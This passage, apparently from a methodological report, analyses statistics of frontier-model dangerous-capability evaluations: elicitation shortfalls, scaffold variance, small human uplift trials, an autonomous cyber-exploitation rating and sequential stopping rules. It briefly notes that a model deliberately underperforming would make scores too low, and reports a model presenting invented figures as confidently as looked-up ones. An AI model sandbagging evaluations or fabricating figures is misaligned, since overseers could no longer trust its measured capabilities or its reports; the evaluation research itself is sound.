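The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. Larger budgets may have raised scores only slightly on the software tests partly because the usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

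The gains from repeated submissions depend on giving credit if any submission is right. In real use, someone would have to know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. An attacker can often check quickly whether a software attack worked, but a laboratory experiment may take weeks. The 25.2-point gain is therefore more relevant to cyber tests than to most biology tests.

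Token budgets have a large effect in cyber tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. AISI's earlier study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solvable at 50 million. The average run with the larger limit cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

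In that study, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern for seven models on two simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance levelled off on the larger network after it had completed most of the steps. A score that is still rising at the end of the budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

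Other studies varied the scaffold around the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) was a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds on five models, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

For Claude Opus 4.7, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points on the harder questions, or by 28 points after Starace removed runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only six points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but they did not. One scaffold had a different set of tools, so the comparison isn't perfect. The difference between best and worst also can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap, and GPT-5.5's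 may be mostly chance.

The same problem is worse in smaller tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gave three models 15 customer-service tasks with each of four scaffolds. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points, or four tasks, across the scaffolds. But the noise from running each task only once was about 13 points, so the study treats the result as a rough estimate.

Public leaderboards provide more data, but under less controlled conditions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries for a test of 500 programming problems. Scores for the same model typically spanned 15.6 points across different scaffolds, compared with 5.4 points when a team resubmitted the same model and scaffold. Some of the larger range may reflect differences in the teams' skill and effort, but these differences still matter for safety because a company's testers and a model's later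 users also differ in these ways.

### Random variation between setups

If a company chose its setup more or less at random from many reasonable ones, it could treat the choice as another source of variance. Suppose it tests a model with S setups on the same T tasks, with R runs of each task in each setup. The variance of the average score is then:

σ²(setup)/S + σ²(task)/T + σ²(task × setup)/(TS) + σ²(run)/(TSR)

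σ²(setup) measures how much the average score differs between setups, and σ²(task × setup) measures how much particular setups suit particular tasks. More tasks reduce every term except the first, which falls only if the company tries more setups.

Starace's 14-point range for Opus 4.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points between scaffolds, if their effects follow a bell curve. Suppose setups vary by that much on a 60-question test like the one for tacit knowledge, where the questions contribute a standard error of 6.2 points. With one setup, the total standard error is:

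√(8² + 6.2²) ≈ 10.1 points

The 95% margin is then about 20 points instead of 12. Testing four setups would reduce it to about 15 points, even if the uncertainty from the questions stayed the same. Reporting only the 12-point margin would leave out the error from the choice of setup, which is larger than the error from the questions.

σ(setup) is hard to estimate. With results from only three setups, its 95% interval runs from about half to more than six times the estimate. Hardy and colleagues combined benchmarks partly for this reason. Scaffold effects also differed widely between benchmarks. Agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results, where 1 means the same order.

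Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but solve different tasks. A company worried about specific dangerous tasks could count a task as solved if the model succeeds with any of the scaffolds, instead of averaging results across scaffolds.

### The shortfall that averaging leaves

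An average over setups estimates how well the model does with a typical one, but an attacker would look for the best. If three setups have true success rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, their average is 50% however much testing is done, but an attacker using the best setup would succeed 60% of the time. A setup the tester didn't think of might reach 70%. Except through luck or faulty grading, these errors can only make the score too low, because the model can't do better in a test than its best possible performance. A model that deliberately underperforms also makes the score too low.

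The size of the shortfall depends on how hard the tester tries. Starace cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with basic elicitation and 62% with stronger elicitation. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting the scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds.

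A company also has fewer people looking for good setups than the public does after release. Suppose the average scores of different setups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of three setups will score about 7 points above the overall average, the best of ten about 12 and the best of a hundred about 20. If the company tries three setups and users try a hundred, the users' best result will be about 13 points higher than the company's, even if no user is more skilled than the testers.

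Reporting the best setup's score reduces the shortfall but introduces a smaller overestimate. Suppose three setups are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%. If their results on 60 tasks are independent, the highest score will be about 55% on average. A company can avoid this error by choosing the best setup on practice tasks and then using it on the real ones. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends pilot studies, a clear baseline for comparison and care to keep test answers from leaking into the preparation. It also advises testers to fix obvious failures and try other prompts before concluding that a model lacks a skill.

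### Estimating a safety margin

A company can allow for the remaining shortfall with a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the level it believes to be dangerous. If it considers a success rate of 50% dangerous and expects better elicitation to raise the score by up to 15 points, it should act at 35%.

One way to estimate the gap is to test earlier models on similar tasks, with both ordinary and strong elicitation, and measure how much they gained. The average gain isn't enough, because about half of models would gain more. If the gains follow a bell curve, a margin that covers the next model with 95% confidence is:

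m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average gain, s is the standard deviation of the gains, n is the number of earlier models and t is a factor that allows for small samples. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a larger budget raised six models' FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, t is 2.015 and the margin is about 36 points.

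A 36-point margin would be useless on TroubleshootingBench because almost any model would then trigger the indicative threshold of 36.4%. On HealthBench, the same method would give a margin of only about one point. The gain on one subject is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another, so a company needs estimates from tasks like its own. When the estimate is as uncertain as it is for FrontierMath, running the actual test with a larger budget may be more useful than adding a margin.

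Even a good estimate of how much a small token budget understates a model's capability can become too low as new models are released. AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do. Among models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. If that pace continued and the larger budget's trend stayed 60% steeper, horizons at the larger budget would double every 2.9 months. The ratio between the two horizons would then grow from about seven today to about 20 in a year. A company that tested with the smaller budget and still allowed for a sevenfold shortfall would by then have far too small a margin.

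Tools also improve after a company has finished testing. AISI expects falling prices to make large budgets affordable to more people, and users can build better scaffolds for a model they already have. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as five to 20 times more training compute. AISI also suggests using elicitation experiments to forecast what later models can do, since results from today's best setup may show what will soon be easy.

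A margin therefore has to cover the current shortfall and any improvement before the next test. Testing more often allows a smaller margin, which reduces false alarms, but only if the company can still add safeguards when the results get worse. It can do this for a model that runs on its own servers. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't add safeguards to the copies people already have, so the margin would have to cover every later improvement in tools.

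## Trials with a few human participants: Claude Mythos 5

An automated test measures what a model can do alone, but most thresholds concern what people could do with its help. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. These trials need people with relevant skills, often for several days, so many have very few participants.

Anthropic ran three exercises with human participants to test Claude Mythos 5. In one, chemists with PhDs worked alone on a chemical threat scenario. In another, teams of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user planned a biological one. In the third, a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

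| Exercise | With Mythos 5 | Without it | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 7 chemists | 3 chemists with only the internet | outside experts |
| Biology scenario | 5 teams of three | none | outside experts |
| Plant disease | 6 teams of two | none | outside experts |

Only the chemistry exercise had a control group that worked without the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the chemists to the two groups at random. If it didn't, one group may have had better chemists. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the graders knew who had produced each plan. If they did, their expectations may have affected the scores.

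### Generalists against specialists

Of the six biologists in the plant-disease exercise, three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic inferred that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. It considered this the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2, Anthropic's upper biological threshold.

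A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a ranking. If the type of team made no difference, the generalists would be equally likely to take any three of the six places. There are 20 ways to choose three places:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

In four of these, generalists take the top two places, because the third generalist team can finish in any of the four remaining places. A result at least this favourable to the generalists would therefore occur 20% of the time (4/20). Even if all three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams, the figure would have been 5%. A test that used the whole ranking would give between 10% and 35%, depending on where the third generalist team finished, which Anthropic doesn't report.

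So the result is very weak evidence that generalists do better than specialists. But Anthropic claimed only that the specialists had lost their advantage, and to judge that, we need to know how likely the result would be if the specialists still had one. For the next table, we assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both types of team, and we measure the specialists' advantage in standard deviations of the scores within each type.

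| Specialists' true advantage | Chance that a specialist team beats a generalist team | Chance of two generalist teams beating all the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64% | 9% |
| 1 standard deviation | 76% | 3% |

The result is almost seven times as likely if specialist teams have no advantage over generalist teams as it is if they have an advantage of one standard deviation, which gives Anthropic's inference some support. At 95% confidence, the result rules out advantages larger than about 0.8 standard deviations. But with an advantage of that size, a specialist team would beat a generalist team about 71% of the time.

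### Showing that two groups are equal

No trial can show that two groups are exactly equal, because a small enough difference is always consistent with the data. In an equivalence test, the tester first states a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends this for uplift trials instead of reporting "no significant difference", which may only mean that the trial was too small. With three teams of each type, specialists can show a significant advantage only by taking the top three places. If their true advantage were one standard deviation, they would do that only 26% of the time.

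If generalists with the model really were as good as specialists, a company that chose a margin of half a standard deviation would need about 50 teams of each type to have an 80% chance of showing this. A margin of one standard deviation would still require about 14 of each type. CB-2 concerns expertise that very few people have, so 50 suitable specialists may not exist. Having each team work on several problems would reduce the effect of luck on any one problem, but not the effect of having so few specialists.

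The exercise also can't show that the model removed an advantage, because nobody worked without the model. The specialists might have had little advantage on a 16-hour planning task even without it. To measure how much the model reduced their advantage, a company would need to test both types of team with and without it. Matching the precision of the simpler comparison would take four times as many teams in total.

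The most direct comparison for the threshold is between generalists with the model and specialists without it. Anthropic gave the model to the specialists too, which probably made them harder for the generalists to match. The generalists' result is therefore more worrying than it would otherwise be.

A group without the model would also have helped to measure how much time the model saved. The graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours in the exercise, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. This suggests a very large saving, but the graders were guessing, because nobody in the exercise worked without the model.

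Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone. If the model could have written equally good plans by itself, the specialists and generalists may have done equally well because neither group added much. Anthropic included this test in an earlier trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. Twelve biologists using the model averaged 4.3 failures, and the model alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. The biologists seem to have added little, although five runs are too few to be sure.

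### Seven chemists against three

The p-value in a one-sided permutation test is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the model as the one observed, if the model made no difference. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten chemists work without the model, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%. The test gives this value only if every chemist with the model outscores all three without it.

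The trial compares seven chemists with three, which makes 21 pairs. A rank-based test gives a p-value below 5% only if the chemist with the model scores higher in at least 19 of them. Anthropic reports that the model provided "significant uplift" over the control group, but gives neither the scores nor the test, so readers can't tell whether "significant" means statistically significant.

The trial would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true effect were at least about 1.9 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a chemist with the model would outscore one without it 91% of the time. If the effect were one standard deviation, which many companies would still consider large, the trial would miss it more than 60% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they want a 95% chance of detecting the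 smallest effect that would matter. A trial of this size would have that chance only if the effect were at least about 2.5 standard deviations.

Dividing the ten chemists evenly would lower the 80% figure only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7. Having every chemist work on two similar problems, one with the model and one without, in random order, would help much more because each person would serve as their own control. If a chemist's scores on the two problems had a correlation of 0.5, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. However, chemists who start with the model may use what they learned from it on the second problem.

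The earlier trial of Mythos Preview was better able to detect an effect because it compared 12 biologists who had the model with six who had only the internet. It could reliably detect an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic found that the biologists with the model wrote significantly better protocols. Anthropic did not include this trial in its tests of Mythos 5.

Comparisons between models in that trial were less reliable because the groups had different amounts of time. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 had four days to complete the task and averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, so the higher average does not necessarily mean that the newer model was less helpful.

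### A trial with 153 novices

The trial of mid-2025 models in a real laboratory shows that a more rigorous design is possible. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The team publicly registered its main outcome before the trial began, so it couldn't choose a more convenient one afterwards.

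That outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide despite the 153 participants because only nine people completed the tasks. The team planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

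Whether the trial is reassuring depends on the margin, meaning the smallest improvement that would matter for safety. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example, and the interval rules that out for these models and participants, but it does not rule out a doubling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some basis for choosing a margin. Its forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A company that considered a smaller increase in risk unacceptable would need a lower margin and a larger trial to test it.

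Hong and colleagues got more information from the same participants by measuring partial progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These results aren't independent evidence, because the same people went through the steps in order, and someone who fails at an early step can't complete the later ones. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. After seeing the low completion rates, the team also decided to use partial pooling across the tasks, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

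The effect also depends on the kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to AI models helped novices substantially on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Anthropic's three exercises also tested planning rather than laboratory work, so their results may overstate how much the model would help someone carry out a plan.

Large trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it ran. A good set of test questions costs about as much to build. The bigger obstacle is finding people who can run such a trial. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

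METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. A company would then sometimes release a model before the trial covering it had finished. The approach therefore suits only models whose safeguards the company can still strengthen after release, and only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

### What a small trial can find

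A small trial is much better at finding common problems than at measuring an average effect. If a weakness affects half of all plans, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent teams will run into it. For a weakness that affects one plan in 20, the chance is only 23%.

None of the five teams in the biology scenario produced a plan without critical gaps. By the same calculation as for the Elite cyber challenges, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%. All five teams also chose the same broad class of agent. If the model steered them towards it, their failures were not independent and may rule out even less.

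The reasons for the failures may be more useful than their number. Outside testers noticed that Mythos 5 often detected a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it recovered poorly when people pointed out its mistakes. Chemists found that it presented figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. Chemists and biologists reported several of the same weaknesses, so these are less likely to have come from one unusual task or participant.

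These observations also help a company judge how long a reassuring result will last. Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could reduce two of the weaknesses: inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. If a plan failed only because of those weaknesses, the next team might succeed with the same model. A failure caused by weak original ideas would be harder to fix this way.

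Experts can also be wrong about a plan. Anthropic couldn't test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether the gaps the graders found would have stopped a plan from working, or whether the graders missed other gaps.

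## Deciding as evidence arrives: GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating

A company that tests a model over several weeks has to act before it has all the results. OpenAI reached its cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

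The conclusion mattered immediately because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It was already applying its strictest security rules on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described Astra as only possibly Critical. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later and planned to open the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

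OpenAI therefore applied these controls for 25 days before it had an answer. If it had waited, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

### The tests on two hardened targets

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

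OpenAI's experts tested this on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it use the web and run up to 64 agents at once. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

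The first browser result would have been misleading on its own because the target was not fully hardened. OpenAI's 1 September announcement reported the browser success without mentioning the weaker build, which the system card described two days later. The request to adapt the attack was also a small human intervention. It specified which version to attack but not how, and an attacker would have noticed the same problem as soon as the attack failed on an ordinary browser.

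### Whether two targets are "many"

If the two targets had been chosen at random, succeeding on both would show with 95% confidence that Astra could break at least 22% of such systems, because at a 22% success rate it would break both only about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). But OpenAI chose the targets deliberately. It also describes "several" expert-supervised evaluations and gives results for only these two targets. If Astra failed on three others, the lower bound would be about 8%.

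Even 8% could be enough, because "many" refers to a number of systems, not a share. If a thousand systems counted as hardened and critical, 8% would be 80. The main gap in the evidence is that a browser and an operating system may not represent other hardened, critical systems, such as industrial controllers or banking software.

Other results support the rating but don't close this gap. OpenAI built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while attempting it. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), this version developed working attacks for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws and found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, though these counts cover only two products.

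The second condition fits the two tests better, because it mentions hardened targets but not "many" of them. Astra started from a general goal and worked out for itself how to break in. One could object that breaking into a program in a laboratory is only one stage of a cyberattack. OpenAI's summary, however, follows the first condition, for which two targets are weaker evidence. OpenAI writes that Astra can exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems".

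In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and failed all seven Elite challenges. A success rate between 22% and about 35% is consistent with both this and OpenAI's result, because seven failures rule out higher rates and OpenAI's two successes rule out lower ones.

Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. If all nine targets were equally hard and Astra broke two of them, the chance that both were OpenAI's would be 1 in 36. This assumes OpenAI reported every target it tried.

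The test conditions probably explain some of the difference. OpenAI ran many agents in parallel with web access, and its browser test took 41 hours in total. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The targets also differed. Irregular's own browser challenge had one of the main protections switched off, so Astra's success there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra got past that kind of protection as well. A success under strong conditions is better evidence of what Astra can do at its best than a failure under weaker ones.

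### Why a success counts for more than a failure

One verified success proves that a model can break a particular target, so a success can settle the question quickly. Failures only make it less likely that the model can do it, because another attempt or a better setup might work.

The same is true of success rates when dangerous models succeed often and safe ones rarely do. Suppose a safe model would break 10% of targets and a dangerous one 50%. A success is then five times as probable for the dangerous model, and a failure is 0.56 times as probable (50% against 90%), so it takes three failures to outweigh one success. If a safe model would break only 1% of targets, it would take six failures.

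This made GPT-5.6 harder to judge than Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical because it had been unable to carry out end-to-end autonomous attacks on hardened targets. More failures would have strengthened that conclusion only gradually, but a single success could have overturned it.

A success should decide a rating only if it is real, as the weaker browser build shows. An error in the target or the grading can produce a false success, so the few successes that decide a rating need the most careful checks.

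### Wald's sequential test

A sequential test tells a tester when the evidence is strong enough to stop. The best-known one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. For a capability test, it works like this:

1. **Choose two success rates.** Here, a safe model breaks 10% of targets and a dangerous one 50%.
2. **Choose the acceptable error rates.** The company accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss.
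3. **Calculate two limits.** The upper limit is 0.99/0.10 = 9.9, and the lower limit is 0.01/0.90 ≈ 0.011.
4. **Update a ratio after every target.** The ratio starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 5 after a success and by 0.56 after a failure.
5. **Stop at a limit.** The company acts if the ratio reaches 9.9 and clears the model if it falls to 0.011. Between the limits, it tests another target.

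The ratio measures how much more probable the results are for a dangerous model than for a safe one. The limits follow from the error rates. A dangerous model should trigger action 99% of the time and a safe one at most 10% of the time, so results that trigger action should be about 9.9 times as probable for the dangerous model.

| Results | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 5 | continue |
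| 2 successes | 25 | act |
| 2 failures, then 2 successes | 7.7 | continue |
| 2 failures, then 3 successes | 39 | act |
| 7 failures | 0.016 | continue |
| 8 failures | 0.009 | clear |
| 1 success, then 11 failures | 0.008 | clear |

Two straight successes are enough to act, but clearing the model takes eight straight failures. Part of this difference comes from the company's choice to accept more false alarms than misses. If the limit were 1% for both errors, acting would take three straight successes and clearing the model would still take eight straight failures.

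This test has a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a miss rate of about 0.8%, both lower than planned, because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. It needs about six targets on average for a dangerous model and 12 for a safe one. A test with a fixed number of targets would need 17 to stay within the planned error rates, and the rule would be to act if the model succeeded on four or more.

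The test is less reliable for models whose success rate falls between the two chosen rates. A model that breaks 25% of targets would trigger action a little more than half the time. A company that considers 25% dangerous should use that as its higher rate and expect to need more targets.

If OpenAI had used this rule, its two expert-led successes would have triggered action. Irregular's seven failures alone would have been one failure short of clearing the model. If the tester had started with those seven failures and then added OpenAI's two successes, the ratio would be 0.41 and the test would continue. The order matters because the test stops as soon as the ratio reaches a limit. The rule also assumes that the targets come from the same population and the model attempts them under similar conditions, which was not true of these nine targets.

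A company also needs to decide how to treat the model while the ratio is between the limits. In August, OpenAI chose to apply the stricter controls until it knew more.

### Why looking early causes errors

Wald's limits account for a check after every target, but ordinary tests do not. Suppose a company wants to rule out a success rate of 50%, so it calculates an exact 95% upper bound after every task and clears the model as soon as the bound falls below 50%. If the company checked only once, after a fixed number of tasks, a model with a true rate of 50% would pass at most 5% of the time. With a check after each of 30 tasks, it would pass about 13% of the time, because each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to look like inability.

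The problem gets worse with more checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

An anytime-valid test keeps the error rate within its limit whenever the tester stops, even for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a release date. In one form of the test, the tester starts with $1 and makes a series of bets against the claim that the model is safe. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is then at most 10%, so a tester who rejects the claim at $10 has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

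Wald's ratio already behaves like such a bet. A safe model multiplies the ratio by 5 with probability 0.1 and by 0.556 with probability 0.9:

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 ≈ 1

The ratio therefore doesn't grow on average. To keep misses at 1%, the tester makes the opposite bet, against the claim that the model is dangerous, and clears the model when $1 has grown to $100. Eight straight failures turn $1 into $110. As before, the tester acts after two straight successes and clears the model after eight straight failures.

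This flexibility can make a test less sensitive. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations in which an ordinary test detects a real effect 91% of the time. The sequential ratio test detects the effect 79% of the time, even when the tester knows its size in advance.

Koning and van Meer show how to avoid this loss. The tester plans an ordinary test and, as results arrive, calculates the probability that the completed test would reject the hypothesis if the hypothesis were true. Once all the results are in, this gives the same answer as the planned test. In the 17-target test, the tester can stop at the fourth success, or clear the model at the 14th failure, because the remaining targets can't change the result.

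Waiting until a test's result is certain saves relatively little time. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) instead stop when the predicted probability of rejection passes a high limit. In their typical examples, this saved about 20% to 25% of the samples when the hypothesis was false. Matching the ordinary test's sensitivity required a maximum sample only about 2% larger.

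### Looking for the worst case

Testers often choose the next task after seeing how the model did on the last one. If Astra does well on browsers, they may test it on more browsers. This is a sensible way to find dangerous skills, but the results no longer estimate an average success rate, because the testers chose tasks that suit the model.

Zhou and colleagues developed a method for this kind of search. Their audits look for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly. The mathematics is the same for a test of dangerous capabilities, which would look for kinds of target on which the model performs too well.

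The method tests two claims at once. The first is that no problem group above a certain size exists. Evidence against it can build up starting with the first case, so the tester may be able to reject it early. The second is that the tester's search will find a problem group within a stated budget of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this second claim before the budget runs out, because a search that has failed so far could still succeed. A tester can therefore report a problem early but must use the whole budget before passing the system.

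One experiment simulated an AI system that had become worse at answering some chemistry questions. A tester who already knew where the problem was could detect it after 15 to 25 questions. Searches that followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the system, so the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how well the search can find such problems.

They also tested real software that extracts information from clinical notes. The software agreed with human reviewers on 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive search concentrated on the categories with the lowest agreement, although it had no information about which category each case belonged to. An average across cyber targets could hide an unusually strong skill, just as the 88% average hid the weak categories.

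To clear a model with this method, a company would have to decide in advance how many hardened targets to try and then try them all. It would also need testers who are good at finding what the model does best.

### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian tester can look at the results at any time, because the posterior depends on the prior and the results, not on the reason for stopping. If a model initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, two straight successes raise that chance to 86%, and eight straight failures lower it to 0.2%. But Holmes and Walker point out that Bayesian designs typically don't guarantee a limit on false positives.

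*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian method from AISI that stops testing a question or group of questions once the interval for the success rate is narrow enough. It can also stop when more data would hardly narrow the interval.

Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The average score changed by 0.6 percentage points, and the largest change was 2.2 points. For questions with right or wrong answers, it would have saved between 59% and 84% of the runs.

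A rule like this could stop too early when successes are rare, so Optstop requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a simple calculation with a uniform prior, 81 straight failures would narrow a 97% interval to less than five percentage points, and about 416 would narrow it to less than one. Pilditch checked this safeguard separately because even the weakest model in the main experiment scored about 5%, above that threshold.

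Seven Elite challenges are far too few to meet optstop's standard for precision. A company also does not need a precise estimate if it only wants to know whether a model is above or below a threshold. A model that solved nine of ten tasks would be clearly above a 35% threshold, although its true success rate would still be very uncertain.

Pilditch's method also requires tasks within a group to be interchangeable and in random order. If a tester started with the easiest cyber challenges, the interval could narrow before the model attempted any hard ones.

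### When the model changes during testing

Companies often test several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. If five safe checkpoints each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. A company could also keep retraining a dangerous model until a version passed. If the test misses 1% of dangerous versions, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 5%.

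The betting method can control false alarms across all the checkpoints. If every checkpoint so far is safe, the tester's money doesn't grow on average, so the tester can carry it over from one checkpoint to the next. If the money reaches $10, the tester can reject the claim that every checkpoint so far was safe, but may not know which one was dangerous.

Failures by earlier checkpoints don't count toward clearing the latest one, because those models may have been weaker. The tester has to start again from $1, and clearing even a model that fails every time takes eight new failures. Earlier successes are more useful, because a later checkpoint usually keeps the skills of an earlier one.

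Earlier failures can also delay the detection of a new skill. Suppose early checkpoints fail on five targets and a later one succeeds on every target. If the tester keeps a single ratio, it takes four straight successes to reach the upper limit, instead of the two it would take without the earlier failures. Zhou and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. With equal stakes on ten possible starting points, three successes would be enough. In their experiments, the best way to detect problems combined this approach with estimates that adapt to the results.

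### Why more runs can't replace new targets

A stopping rule controls the error from chance only if each result adds as much information as the rule assumes. Suppose a model always gets the same outcome when it repeats a target. Eight failed runs at one target then give no more evidence than one failed run, so they lower the chance of danger only from 20% to 12%. Wald's test would count them as eight separate targets, lower the chance to 0.2%, and clear the model.

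Successes may not be independent either. Astra broke the official browser by adapting the attack it had already built, so its two browser results are not independent successes. If a tester had counted them as two, Wald's test would have triggered action without the operating-system test.

The choice of targets also limits what OpenAI can conclude. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that a tester needs to decide which mix of tasks the result should cover. Guaranteeing a result for the average across a fixed mix requires far fewer tests than guaranteeing one for every kind of task separately. In a simple case with equally important groups, the number of tests needed for separate guarantees grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of groups. If OpenAI wanted separate guarantees for browsers, operating systems, databases, phones and network equipment, it might need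 five times as many tests as for a single guarantee about their average.

New targets become more valuable as models find flaws because, as Irregular notes, once a flaw is public, a test can no longer measure whether a model would have discovered it. OpenAI reported Astra's findings to the maintainers of the browser and the operating system. Later models can attempt the same products, but they will have to find different flaws.

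## Acting before the evidence is clear: Claude Opus 4 and the cost of each error

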